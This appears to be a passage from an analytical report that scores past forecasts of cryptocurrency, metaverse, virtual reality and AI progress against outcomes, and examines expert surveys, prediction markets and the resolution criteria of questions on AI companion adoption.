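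Its forecast implies $7.4 billion in 2025. The closest available comparison is weak. *How much is the NFT market worth?* (2025), by CoinLedger, which sells crypto tax software, reports that NFT revenue peaked at $1.58 billion in 2022 and settled at $600–700 million by 2024 and 2025. It also gives a "market size" of $342.94 billion for 2022, more than 200 times its revenue figure for that year. If the revenue figure is roughly right and covers the same companies, the smaller forecast was also about ten times too high. CoinLedger counts 11.64 million NFT users in 2025, or about one person in 700.

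Even the state of the NFT market in early 2022 was hard to establish at the time. That May, Fortune (2022) compared a claim that NFT sales were "flatlining" with data from other trackers that did not show this. Weekly transactions had reached $3.9 billion in February and then dropped. Ethan McMahon, an economist at the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis, disputed that the market was declining and thought it was "looking up".

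### Price forecasts in both directions

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made the best-known forecast that was too low. In March 2018, when bitcoin cost around $10,000, Rogoff (2018) told CNBC that $100 was "a lot more likely than $100,000 ten years from now". His reason was that people had little use for it. Bitcoin's "actual uses as a transaction vehicle are very small", he argued, apart from money laundering and tax evasion, according to Meyer (2018), in *Where Will Bitcoin Be in a Decade?*

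Bitcoin first reached $100,000 in December 2024, according to Bitcoin News. In August 2025, with the price at about $113,000, Rogoff publicly asked what he had missed. He said he had been "far too optimistic" that American regulators would impose strict rules, according to The Defiant's *Harvard’s Rogoff Concedes 2018 Bitcoin Call Miss as Price Tops $113,000*. He also admitted that he had underestimated demand from the underground economy and had not foreseen that senior officials would hold large amounts of cryptocurrency themselves.

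Bitcoin News overstated Rogoff's 2018 forecast by summarising it as a claim that bitcoin would "never" reach $100,000. He compared the chances of two prices in March 2028, which is still more than a year away. But he also expected bitcoin to be worth "a tiny fraction" of its 2018 price by then, and it currently costs about four times that price. The Federal Reserve's surveys suggest that he was right about ordinary payments, at least in the United States. His mistake was to infer a low price from low use, while many optimists wrongly took a high price as evidence of wide use.

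The best-known forecast that was too high is the stock-to-flow model, published in 2019 under the pseudonym PlanB. The model divides the existing stock of bitcoin by the amount that miners produce in a year. This ratio roughly doubles every four years because the software halves the rate of new production. PlanB fitted a curve to past values of the ratio and bitcoin's price, and expected the price to pass $100,000 by the end of 2021. It ended that year at about $46,000. The model bases bitcoin's price on supply alone and leaves out demand. Its close fit to past prices was weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise steeply over the same decade will correlate closely.

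Standard Chartered came much closer. In April 2023, when bitcoin cost less than $30,000, the bank forecast that it would reach $100,000 by the end of 2024. It ended the year at about $93,000. A miss of only 7% is impressive for a forecast that the price would more than triple, but the bank had raised its target to $120,000 in July 2023, which was less accurate.

| Forecast | Target | Price at that date | Forecast ÷ outcome |
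|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-to-flow model | $100,000 by the end of 2021 | about $46,000 | 2.2 |
| Standard Chartered, April 2023 | $100,000 by the end of 2024 | about $93,000 | 1.1 |
| Standard Chartered, July 2023 | $120,000 by the end of 2024 | about $93,000 | 1.3 |
| Bernstein, reported in October 2026 | $125,000 by December 2026 | about $43,000 so far | 2.9 |

The last row is the research firm Bernstein's target of $125,000 for Bitcoin by December. On October 5, 2026, Daodu (2026) calculated in *Bernstein Says $125,000 by December* that reaching it required a 45% rise. Bitcoin has halved since then. It fell below $41,000 on December 5, its lowest level since January 2024, and last traded at $42,887 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*). The immediate cause was a warning from the US National Security Agency and large technology companies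 that AI advances had made upgrading encryption urgent, although *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) traces the decline back to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October.

Standard Chartered responded to the fall by cutting its 2027 forecast from $200,000 to $100,000. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when circumstances change, but if a bank raises its target after the price rises and cuts it after the price falls, its forecasts add little information to the current price, and one that turns out to be close could easily be luck.

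### Why new holders did not become everyday users

A rising price gives people a reason to buy that is unrelated to the product's usefulness. They see that earlier buyers have made money, and they hope to sell for more than they paid. Their purchases push the price up further and attract more buyers. This can continue until few new buyers are left or bad news arrives, even if no shops accept bitcoin.

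The same expectation discourages spending. In 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. *Bitcoin trading to its lowest since 2024* (2026) reports that bitcoin reached a record price of $126,210 on October 6, 2025, at which those coins would have been worth $1.26 billion. Someone who expects the price to rise would do better to spend dollars instead, or to sell the bitcoin if they expect it to fall. Shops also have reason to avoid bitcoin, because a day's takings can lose a tenth of their value overnight. American tax law further discourages spending by treating each purchase with cryptocurrency as a sale of property, so a customer may owe tax on the gain.

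Unlike investing in bitcoin, paying with it also depends on whether the seller will accept it. This fits the Federal Reserve's finding that the recipient's preference is the most common reason for using it. A rising price can attract millions of investors without making shops more willing to accept bitcoin.

The number of people who use an ordinary new product typically rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once most people who want it have it. The number who hold a speculative asset tends to follow its price down as well as up. During a boom the two curves look alike, so a forecaster who mistakes a boom for the steep middle of ordinary adoption will predict far too much growth. Crypto.com's own data showed that growth in the number of owners peaked in May 2021, a month after bitcoin's price reached a temporary high of over $64,000, and slowed for the rest of the year. Despite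 this warning, the company based its January forecast on the average for the whole year.

Bitcoin's price is not a reliable guide to how many people hold cryptocurrency. Its record in October 2025 was nearly twice its April 2021 high, yet 9% of American adults held cryptocurrency in 2025, compared with 11% in 2021. Some people who lost money in 2022 presumably stayed away, while funds and companies bought much larger amounts than a typical household does.

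This distortion should not apply to AI companions, because people don't subscribe to them hoping to resell them at a profit. But a rise in the value of AI companion companies would be just as poor a guide to how many people use their products.

### Exchange-traded funds and stablecoins

Cryptocurrency has had some success, even after the latest crash. About one in ten American adults still used it in some way in 2025, and a person who bought bitcoin when Rogoff dismissed it would still have roughly four times as much money. The strongest evidence of this success comes from two products that played little part in most people's experience of the 2021 boom.

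The US regulator approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin directly in January 2024. People can buy shares in these funds through an ordinary brokerage account, without joining a crypto exchange. Billions of dollars flowed in within weeks, and bitcoin's price set a new record that March, as Gemini noted. The funds made cryptocurrency a routine choice for investors, which many critics had thought regulators would never allow. But they add little to everyday use, because people can't pay for things with shares in a bitcoin fund. They may also have added few holders, at most 1.3 million individuals by Crypto.com's rough estimate for mid-2025. Investors can also withdraw their money easily. *Bitcoin’s Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) reported withdrawals of $6.2 billion from bitcoin funds at the start of December 2026, before the worst of the price fall.

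Stablecoins are closer to money than other cryptocurrencies are, because their issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar, by holding dollars or government bonds in reserve. The total in circulation grew from about $130 billion at the end of 2023 to about $300 billion in late 2025. People have little reason to hold a stablecoin except to use it, since its price is not supposed to rise. Growth in stablecoins is therefore better evidence of use than growth in bitcoin's price.

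Much stablecoin use is still trading. Investors keep stablecoins on exchanges between purchases of other cryptocurrencies, so demand for them rises when speculation does. Some people also use them to save in dollars or send money abroad. In the United States, though, the share of adults who bought something or made a payment with cryptocurrency was 2% in both 2024 and 2025, while the value of stablecoins in circulation grew by roughly half. Surveys may have missed some stablecoin payments, because respondents might not think of a digital dollar as cryptocurrency, and a payment company could use stablecoins without its customers noticing. Forecasters would learn more about whether cryptocurrency is becoming everyday money from a survey question about stablecoins than from another target for the price of bitcoin.

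## Surveys of experts on blockchain, virtual worlds and AI

Banks, research firms and crypto exchanges can often win business with a large forecast. Expert surveys should be less biased by this incentive because their organisers collect many opinions and publish the spread, but the results still depend heavily on whom the organisers ask and how they word the questions.

### Tipping points by 2025

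In March 2015, when a bitcoin cost less than $300, a World Economic Forum council on software asked executives and experts in information technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur. Respondents could choose a date range, up to "20+ years", or answer "never". The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports 816 responses. For 20 of the 21 items, a majority expected the change by 2025.

| Tipping point | Share expecting it by 2025 | Average expected date | Situation at the end of 2025 |
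|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91% | 2018 | No |
| 10% of reading glasses connect to the internet | 86% | 2023 | Well under 1% |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 81% | 2023 | Roughly 60% |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | 2024 | About 74% |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78% | 2026 | About 0.001% |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | 2025 | No |
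| A government first collects tax via a blockchain | 73% | 2023 | Yes, on a loose reading |
| 10% of world GDP is stored on blockchains | 58% | 2027 | About 3%, on a loose reading |
| An AI first sits on a company's board | 45% | 2026 | Yes, on a loose reading |

Thirteen of the 21 items concerned how common something would become, and none of the thirteen had clearly come true by the end of 2025. The errors varied widely in size. Internet access rose from 43% of the world's population to about 74%, so the forecast of 90% was only 1.2 times the actual figure. Respondents were extending a trend that was already well under way. They did far worse on connected glasses, which hardly anyone owned in 2015. On free storage, the trend reversed when Google ended unlimited free photo storage in 2021.

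The main blockchain item is hard to score because GDP is what an economy produces in a year, which can't be stored. The most sensible reading is that assets on blockchains would be worth a tenth of a year's world output. All cryptocurrencies together were worth a little over $4 trillion at their peak in October 2025, or less than 4% of world output, and their value has fallen a long way since. They were worth only about $4 billion when the council ran its survey, so the respondents were right to expect an extraordinary rise, although it was in price rather than use. The respondents were less confident about this item than about almost any other.

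Each of the other eight items needed to happen only once, and several did. Ohio began accepting business taxes in bitcoin in 2018, although a payment company converted the coins to dollars first. Fewer than ten businesses took part, and the state stopped within a year. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board. Respondents had thought this item the least likely, but a Hong Kong investment firm had already announced a similar appointment in 2014, mostly for publicity. Another item was the first city with more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already met this description in 2015.

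The forecast about driverless cars was right about the technology but far too optimistic about adoption. By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. But Americans own nearly 300 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so even if every new car had been driverless, reaching 10% of vehicles would have taken almost two years of sales. Anyone who did this calculation in 2015 could have seen that reaching 10% by 2025 was very unlikely, however good the software became.

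The council also excluded everyone who answered "never", which made its average dates look earlier. If 60 people out of 100 expect an event in 2025 and the other 40 think it will never happen, this method gives an average date of 2025. A median that treated "never" as the latest possible answer would have included the sceptics.

### A metaverse for half a billion people

In February and March 2022, during the boom that followed Facebook's change of name, the Pew Research Center and Elon University surveyed experts and interested members of the public for *The Metaverse in 2040*. They emailed more than 10,000 people, and 624 of them, at most about 6%, answered at least one question. The organisers warned that the sample was not random.

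Respondents had to choose whether or not the metaverse would be a "truly fully-immersive, well-functioning aspect of daily life" for at least half a billion people by 2040. Anderson and Rainie (2022) report that 54% chose "will" and 46% chose "will not". An expert who put the chance at 55% and one who put it at 95% would both have chosen "will", so the experts' average probability was not necessarily 54% and could have been almost anything from about 27% to 77%.

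The optimists most often argued that profits would attract investment, that the pandemic had given the metaverse a boost and that the technology would probably be ready by 2040. They also expected far more people to find the metaverse useful enough to visit every day, and listed attractive uses in education, medicine and travel. Edward Baig, a technology columnist, wondered how the metaverse could fail to have a profound effect when companies had already invested so much. Elizabeth Hyman expected immersive technology to become the next major computing platform. She ran a trade association that Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies had founded to promote it.

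Many sceptics replied that immersive worlds already existed and attracted only niche audiences. They argued that most people would prefer to spend their time in the real world even if the equipment improved. Others doubted that the equipment would be ready, or thought that fear of surveillance would keep people away. Sceptics also listed harms such as harassment and addiction, which do not necessarily stop a product from becoming popular.

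The question will stay open for another 14 years, but so far the sceptics' argument from existing use has held up much better than the argument from investment. Meta has spent heavily, yet its virtual world has still not attracted a large audience. If full immersion requires a headset, and people replace headsets every five years, half a billion users would need 100 million new headsets a year, more than ten times current shipments.

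Some respondents expected people to prefer digital additions to the real world over fully virtual worlds, which was a more useful prediction than either side of the vote made. Smart glasses have since grown faster than headsets, but this only partly supports the prediction because the standard Ray-Ban Meta glasses have no display.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Experts made the opposite mistake about AI. Later in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) to give probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the outcomes of 38 of these questions.

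Several of the 38 were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
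|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If an event happens, a forecast that gave it a 2.3% chance has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and one that gave it 8.6% scores 0.84. Experts in 2022 expected the Olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

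The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so the four outcomes were not independent. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities, which gives about one in 32,000, would therefore overstate their error. It is fairer to treat the table as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones. But forecasters had made that mistake before. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters in these contests underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

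Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the real figure of 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

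Domain experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which favour simple rules.

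### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest invited its newsletter readers and followers on X to forecast AI's progress over the next year. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the 421 responses, describes most of the forecasters as fairly junior people with some experience in AI. They were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

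| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
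| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, at about 8% too low overall (a geometric mean ratio of 0.92). The forecasters benefited from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from those who answered before the announcement was well below the eventual result.

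Revenue was a different matter. The organisers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an estimate for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. The error therefore has two parts:

forecast: $4.7 billion × 3.4 = $16 billion

outcome: $6.4 billion × 4.75 = $30.4 billion

About half of the error came from an outdated starting figure, which was too low by a factor of 1.36. The implied growth was too low by a factor of 1.40. With the right starting figure and the same growth, the forecast would have been nearly $22 billion, still much too low. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the outcome four times out of five. Only 58% of the revenue intervals contained it, compared with 70% to 87% of the benchmark intervals.

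The forecasters greatly overestimated public attention. Some expected job losses and safety fears to alarm voters during 2025, but this question measured only how many people would rank technology as the top national problem. People can worry about AI, or use it every day, and still tell a pollster that prices matter more.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in 2025 as those who expected it later. All of them had chosen to answer a survey about AI, so we can't infer from this how a random sample of economists would have done.

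### Forecasts scored in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a plan for monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Several of the panel's forecasts proved too low almost immediately. In a survey conducted from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The score therefore exaggerates how suddenly AI improved, but the 2030 forecast was still clearly too low.

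In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person needs. Experts expected 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

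Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts, including his own. On the August 2025 panel, he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

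Some AI forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Even so, the scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the company reached about $20 billion.

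### Capability, revenue and household use

The scored forecasts don't justify concluding that forecasts of AI companion use are probably too low as well. Developers can raise a benchmark score by building a better model, without persuading anybody to change their habits. Revenue requires customers, but it can rise quickly when a few thousand companies spend much more or when existing subscribers move to a more expensive plan. The share of adults who use a product every day rises only if more people form a habit and keep it.

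Of the forecasts that can be scored, the closest to household adoption is about AI use at work. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The forecast was about 0.7 times the actual figure, a smaller underestimate than the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast. But workers may use AI because an employer pays for it or requires it, and neither reason applies to someone looking for company at home. The panel also forecast that about 15% of adults would use AI for companionship daily by 2030, but it is too early to score that forecast.

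Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who have predicted AI capabilities well have been worse at predicting politics, the economy and culture. The main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions were mostly right, including the rise of chatbots and AI assistants, but most of its political and cultural predictions were wrong. One essay is weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with the AI Digest results, in which the same people were nearly right about benchmarks and wrong by a factor of three about public attention.

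A forecaster of companion use should therefore expect AI to improve and get cheaper faster than most experts predict, but should be much less sure how many people will want it as a companion. Better AI could increase use by making conversation more natural, but it could also have little effect on people who do not want an artificial companion, however good it is, much as better headsets have so far done little to increase the use of virtual worlds.

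### Respondents and questions

The choice of respondents explains some of the difference between forecasts of AI and of other technologies. The World Economic Forum relied on people in the technology industry, who had reason to believe in its products. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered questions about both AI and climate technology under the same rules and made large errors in opposite directions, so a general tendency toward optimism or pessimism cannot explain both. Commercial interest also explains the difference only partly. Mark Zuckerberg and the leaders of AI companies all stood to gain from high expectations, yet Todd finds that the AI leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Changes they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

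The questions also differed in design. Most of the AI questions asked for a number on an existing scale only a year or two ahead, and forecasters could see the latest value. The metaverse question looked 18 years ahead and combined an undefined level of immersion with a threshold of half a billion people. This makes the answers harder to interpret, but it does not by itself make them too high. AI researchers' long-range forecasts about famous mathematical problems were far too pessimistic.

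Even precise questions can become impossible to resolve when they depend on one organisation's decisions. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. OpenAI dropped that risk category during the year, so the organisers could not settle the question.

The organisers' choice of topics can also skew the results. The World Economic Forum's council chose changes that it already expected, so its list was more likely to reveal excessive optimism than excessive pessimism. The list had no item for a technology that the council had overlooked. Benchmark designers do something like the opposite by looking for problems that current AI can't solve, which leaves a lot of room for scores to rise.

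The contrast between the metaverse and AI looks even sharper in hindsight, because people now compare the two knowing that the metaverse disappointed and AI did not. In 2015, driverless cars would have seemed a natural example of AI, and forecasts of their adoption were about ten thousand times too high.

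## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms let participants change their forecasts as news arrives, whereas an expert survey records what people thought during the weeks it was open. The markets and platforms also reward participants for being right, and they attach resolution criteria to every question, which should make the forecasts easy to score. These criteria have worked well for questions about prices and laws, but much less well for questions about numbers of users.

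### From trades to a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs 62 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to get back 70 cents on average, so buying looks profitable. Someone who thinks it has a 50% chance would rather bet against it for 38 cents. Purchases push the price up and opposing bets push it down until neither side wants to trade, and people then read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

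This reading assumes that traders share a particular attitude to risk. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reviews theoretical work in which, under this assumption, the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. If a trader with $900 puts the probability at 70% and another with $100 puts it at 20%, the price settles at 65%. Under other assumptions, the price is only a rough guide to the average belief.

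The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Their combined trading since they opened passed $150 billion in April 2026, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026). Two-thirds of Kalshi's trades up to the end of 2025 were on sport. Questions about AI companions are easier to find on Manifold, where anyone can create a market and people bet with play money called mana. Users start with 1,000 free mana and can't convert it to cash, according to a note on Manifold's *Apple Vision Pro breaks 50% annual VR/AR device market share through 2026*.

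### Combining forecasts without trading

Metaculus participants earn points for accurate forecasts instead of trading. Each enters a probability, or a spread of probabilities over possible dates or amounts. The site publishes a "community prediction", which for a yes-or-no question is the median forecast, with more weight on recent ones, so a few extreme answers can't move it far. At one point in Metaculus' *Bitcoin Extremes*, the median chance of bitcoin reaching $100,000 before 2025 was 10%, while the mean was 16.6%.

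Bitcoin did reach that price in time. The Metaculus page now shows a community prediction of 99.9% from 1,146 forecasters, but people could still change their answers after the price had passed the threshold. The site's "baseline score" is more informative because it covers the whole time that a question was open. A forecaster who answers 50% throughout scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The community scored −92.1, the same as someone who had answered about 26% from beginning to end:

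100 × (1 + log₂ 0.264) ≈ −92

Final forecasts can overstate forecasters' accuracy on easier questions too. In Metaculus' *In 2023 will Google, Meta, Amazon, or Apple release an AR headset?* (2022), the final forecast from 136 forecasters was 99%, and the answer was yes. Their baseline score of 50.5 corresponds to a constant forecast of about 71%, which is good but much less impressive than 99%.

### Virtual reality

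At the start of 2023, Meta hoped to raise Horizon Worlds from about 200,000 users to 500,000 in the first half of the year, according to Fortune (2023). In Metaculus' *Will Meta's Horizon Worlds report more than 500,000 active users*, 42 forecasters gave a 3% chance that it would pass 500,000 in any month of 2023. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 1% to 5%. On Manifold, 16 traders put the chance at 4% in a copy of the question, but they could see the Metaculus forecast, so their estimate is hardly independent support.

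The forecasters were right to distrust Meta's target, but they didn't need much insight because they could read in the question's background text that monthly users had fallen by a third during 2022 and that Meta had already cut an earlier goal.

The forecasters may never get credit for their prediction. Manifold's *Will Meta Horizon Worlds report more than 500,000 active users* reproduces the question's criteria, which relied mainly on figures from Meta or the data company Statista. If neither published a figure for any month of 2023 by the end of 2024, the question would resolve as ambiguous. It was still unresolved in January 2025.

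This kind of rule treats success and failure differently. A company that passes a milestone will usually announce it, and the question resolves as yes. A company that falls short has every reason to keep quiet, and the question may then resolve as ambiguous instead of no. Suppose the true chance of success is 3%, that Meta would certainly announce a success, and that figures showing a failure would come out only a quarter of the time. Among the cases that get a yes or no, the share of successes is

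0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.25) ≈ 11%

A forecaster who wants to maximize their score should therefore answer 11%, even if they believe the probability is 3%. Anyone who later scores only the resolved questions will also see too high a share of successes.

Forecasts of headset sales have a longer history of missed dates. In February 2016 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire bet that, within three years, people would buy at least ten million virtual-reality headsets in a single year. In *Virtual reality… millions but not tens of millions… yet*, Lemire (2020) conceded after sales of about five million in each of 2019 and 2020, and paid $100 to the Wikimedia Foundation, but he still expected sales to reach ten million soon. Forecasters had begun answering Metaculus' *When will virtual reality headset sales exceed 10 million units per year?* (2020) in July 2020, and about 70 eventually took part.

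| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When sales would pass ten million a year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Lemire | by early 2019 |
| December 2020 | Lemire | in "a few short years" |
| December 2024 | Metaculus median | August 2025 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus median | March 2026 |

AR Insider's *What's the Device Sales Outlook for VR?* (2026) puts VR device sales at 3.94 million in 2024 and forecasts only 6.85 million in 2029. The research firm Omdia forecast that combined shipments of headsets and smart glasses would fall 12% in 2026, to 6.2 million, according to Apple World Today's *Rebound in declining sales of standalone XR headsets* (2026).

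Part of the drift probably comes from people who answered once and never returned. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters collectively put a quarter of their probability on dates before the end of May 2024, which had passed half a year earlier. Neglect seems the likelier explanation, though some may have expected late figures to show that sales had already passed ten million.

The choice of source also matters. IDC's count of virtual- and augmented-reality headsets passed ten million in 2021, but the question was still open four years later, so the question's administrators evidently did not accept that count. If they had, the forecasts would have been too late instead of too early.

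IDC expected headset sales to reach 50 million a year by 2026, but Metaculus forecasters expected this to take longer. On the 2021 Metaculus question *When will 6DoF enabled virtual and augmented reality headset sales*, which covers headsets that track movement in every direction, the median date was March 2031 as of August 2025, up from November 2030 ten months earlier. Only 13 people had answered.

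Forecasters underestimated Meta's spending on Reality Labs. In Metaculus' *What will Meta's yearly spending on Reality Labs be?*, the median forecast from 12 people was $11 billion, 0.68 times the outcome of $16.1 billion. Their middle 50% range, $6.6 billion to $16.6 billion, just included the outcome. But $16.1 billion is the division's operating loss for 2023, which understates spending because revenue covered some of the costs. For 2022, Fortune gives spending of $15.9 billion, about $2 billion more than the loss. On a strict reading of "spending", the ratio of forecast to outcome would therefore be below 0.68.

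A dozen forecasters underestimated one budget, and several dozen were too early in predicting when sales would reach one figure. These results are too few to establish a track record, and the headset questions aren't independent of each other.

### Cryptocurrency

Questions about prices are easy to settle. In Metaculus' *Maximum price of Bitcoin in 2021?* (2021), the final median from 157 forecasters was $77,200, about 12% above the actual high of $69,200. The question stayed open until the end of October, and bitcoin had already traded above $66,000 by then, so forecasters only had to judge how much further it would rise in two months.

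The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed platform run by the research organisation RAND, had a question closer to adoption. In June 2021, El Salvador's congress voted to make bitcoin legal tender, which courts must recognise as payment for a debt. The initiative's *Following El Salvador, will another country classify Bitcoin as legal tender* (2021) drew 115 forecasters, who gave a 16% chance that a second country would do so by the end of the year. None did, and the Brier score was 0.026. The criteria required a country to complete the legal steps, even if the law took effect later, and accepted ordinary news reports as evidence. A new national currency law is easy to detect, so the question could be resolved without estimating how many people pay with bitcoin.

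Longer-range forecasts look less accurate so far. In Metaculus' *How many countries will recognize Bitcoin as legal tender on 2030-01-01?* (2021), the median forecast among 56 forecasters was 3.9 countries. The Central African Republic followed El Salvador in 2022 but reversed its decision within about a year, and El Salvador made acceptance voluntary in 2025. For the forecast to be right, several more governments would have to recognize Bitcoin as legal tender in the next three years.

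### AI companions

In May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, a Metaculus user asked how large the customer base of any single romantic AI companion would get before 2025. By the time forecasting closed in July 2023, 83 people had answered. According to Metaculus' *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* (2021), their median forecast was 5.84 million customers, with a middle 50% range of 1.08 million to 23.6 million and a 21% chance of more than 30 million. The question resolved as ambiguous in February 2025.

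An administrator would struggle to choose a number because the count depends on who qualifies as a customer. Replika had 10 million registered users by January 2022, already well above the median, but many had presumably left, and most never paid. Character.AI had 20 million monthly active users, according to The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*, but people also use it for adventure stories and conversations with cartoon characters. If only people who pay for a romantic partner count, the answer could be below a million. These counts span most of the forecasters' range, so the median could be far too low, far too high or about right.

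Manifold's *Will there be an AI Companion app (friend, girlfriend, partner etc.)* is better defined. It resolves as yes only if an app has 500 million monthly active users before 2035. The app must "explicitly cater" to companionship, so companions inside WhatsApp or Discord don't count. The market price was 68% in April 2026. To reach 500 million, Character.AI would have to grow 25-fold from its 20 million users, or by about 50% a year for the next eight years.

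That 68% deserves little weight, because one person with a strong opinion could move it a long way. Only 35 people had traded, and their bets totaled about 1,300 mana, not much more than one new user receives for free. The price had been 67% in June 2025, and only one trader had joined since then.

The criteria are also unclear about the most likely route to 500 million users, a general assistant that doubles as a companion. A commenter expected assistants such as Siri to become steadily more companionable. The market's creator was "leaning towards no" on counting personal assistants, because many of their users would only want to get more work done. But ChatGPT and Gemini already have far more than 500 million users. If OpenAI or Google started advertising its assistant as a friend as well, the creator would have to decide whether it "explicitly" caters to companionship. The criteria also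 don't name a source for user numbers.

Manifold's *Will the AI-powered romantic partners market exceed $10 billion yearly revenue* has much longer criteria, which cause other problems. The question covers chatbots, avatars and physical robots before 2030, including features inside social networks and games, and it counts advertising revenue. Someone would have to decide how much of a social network's advertising income belongs to its romantic chatbots. The evidence must be public before January 1, 2030, when no company will yet have reported its full-year 2029 revenue. But the criteria also accept "projections", so the question could be resolved using a forecast instead of actual revenue.

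If credible sources disagree, the majority determines the result. Market-size estimates for AI companions differ many times over, so the result could depend on how many firms publish broad definitions. One commenter unintentionally illustrated this by looking up the robot-vacuum industry as a comparison and finding revenue estimates of $4 billion, $9 billion and $14 billion for the same year. Under the majority rule, that industry would fall short of $10 billion because two of the three estimates are below that figure.

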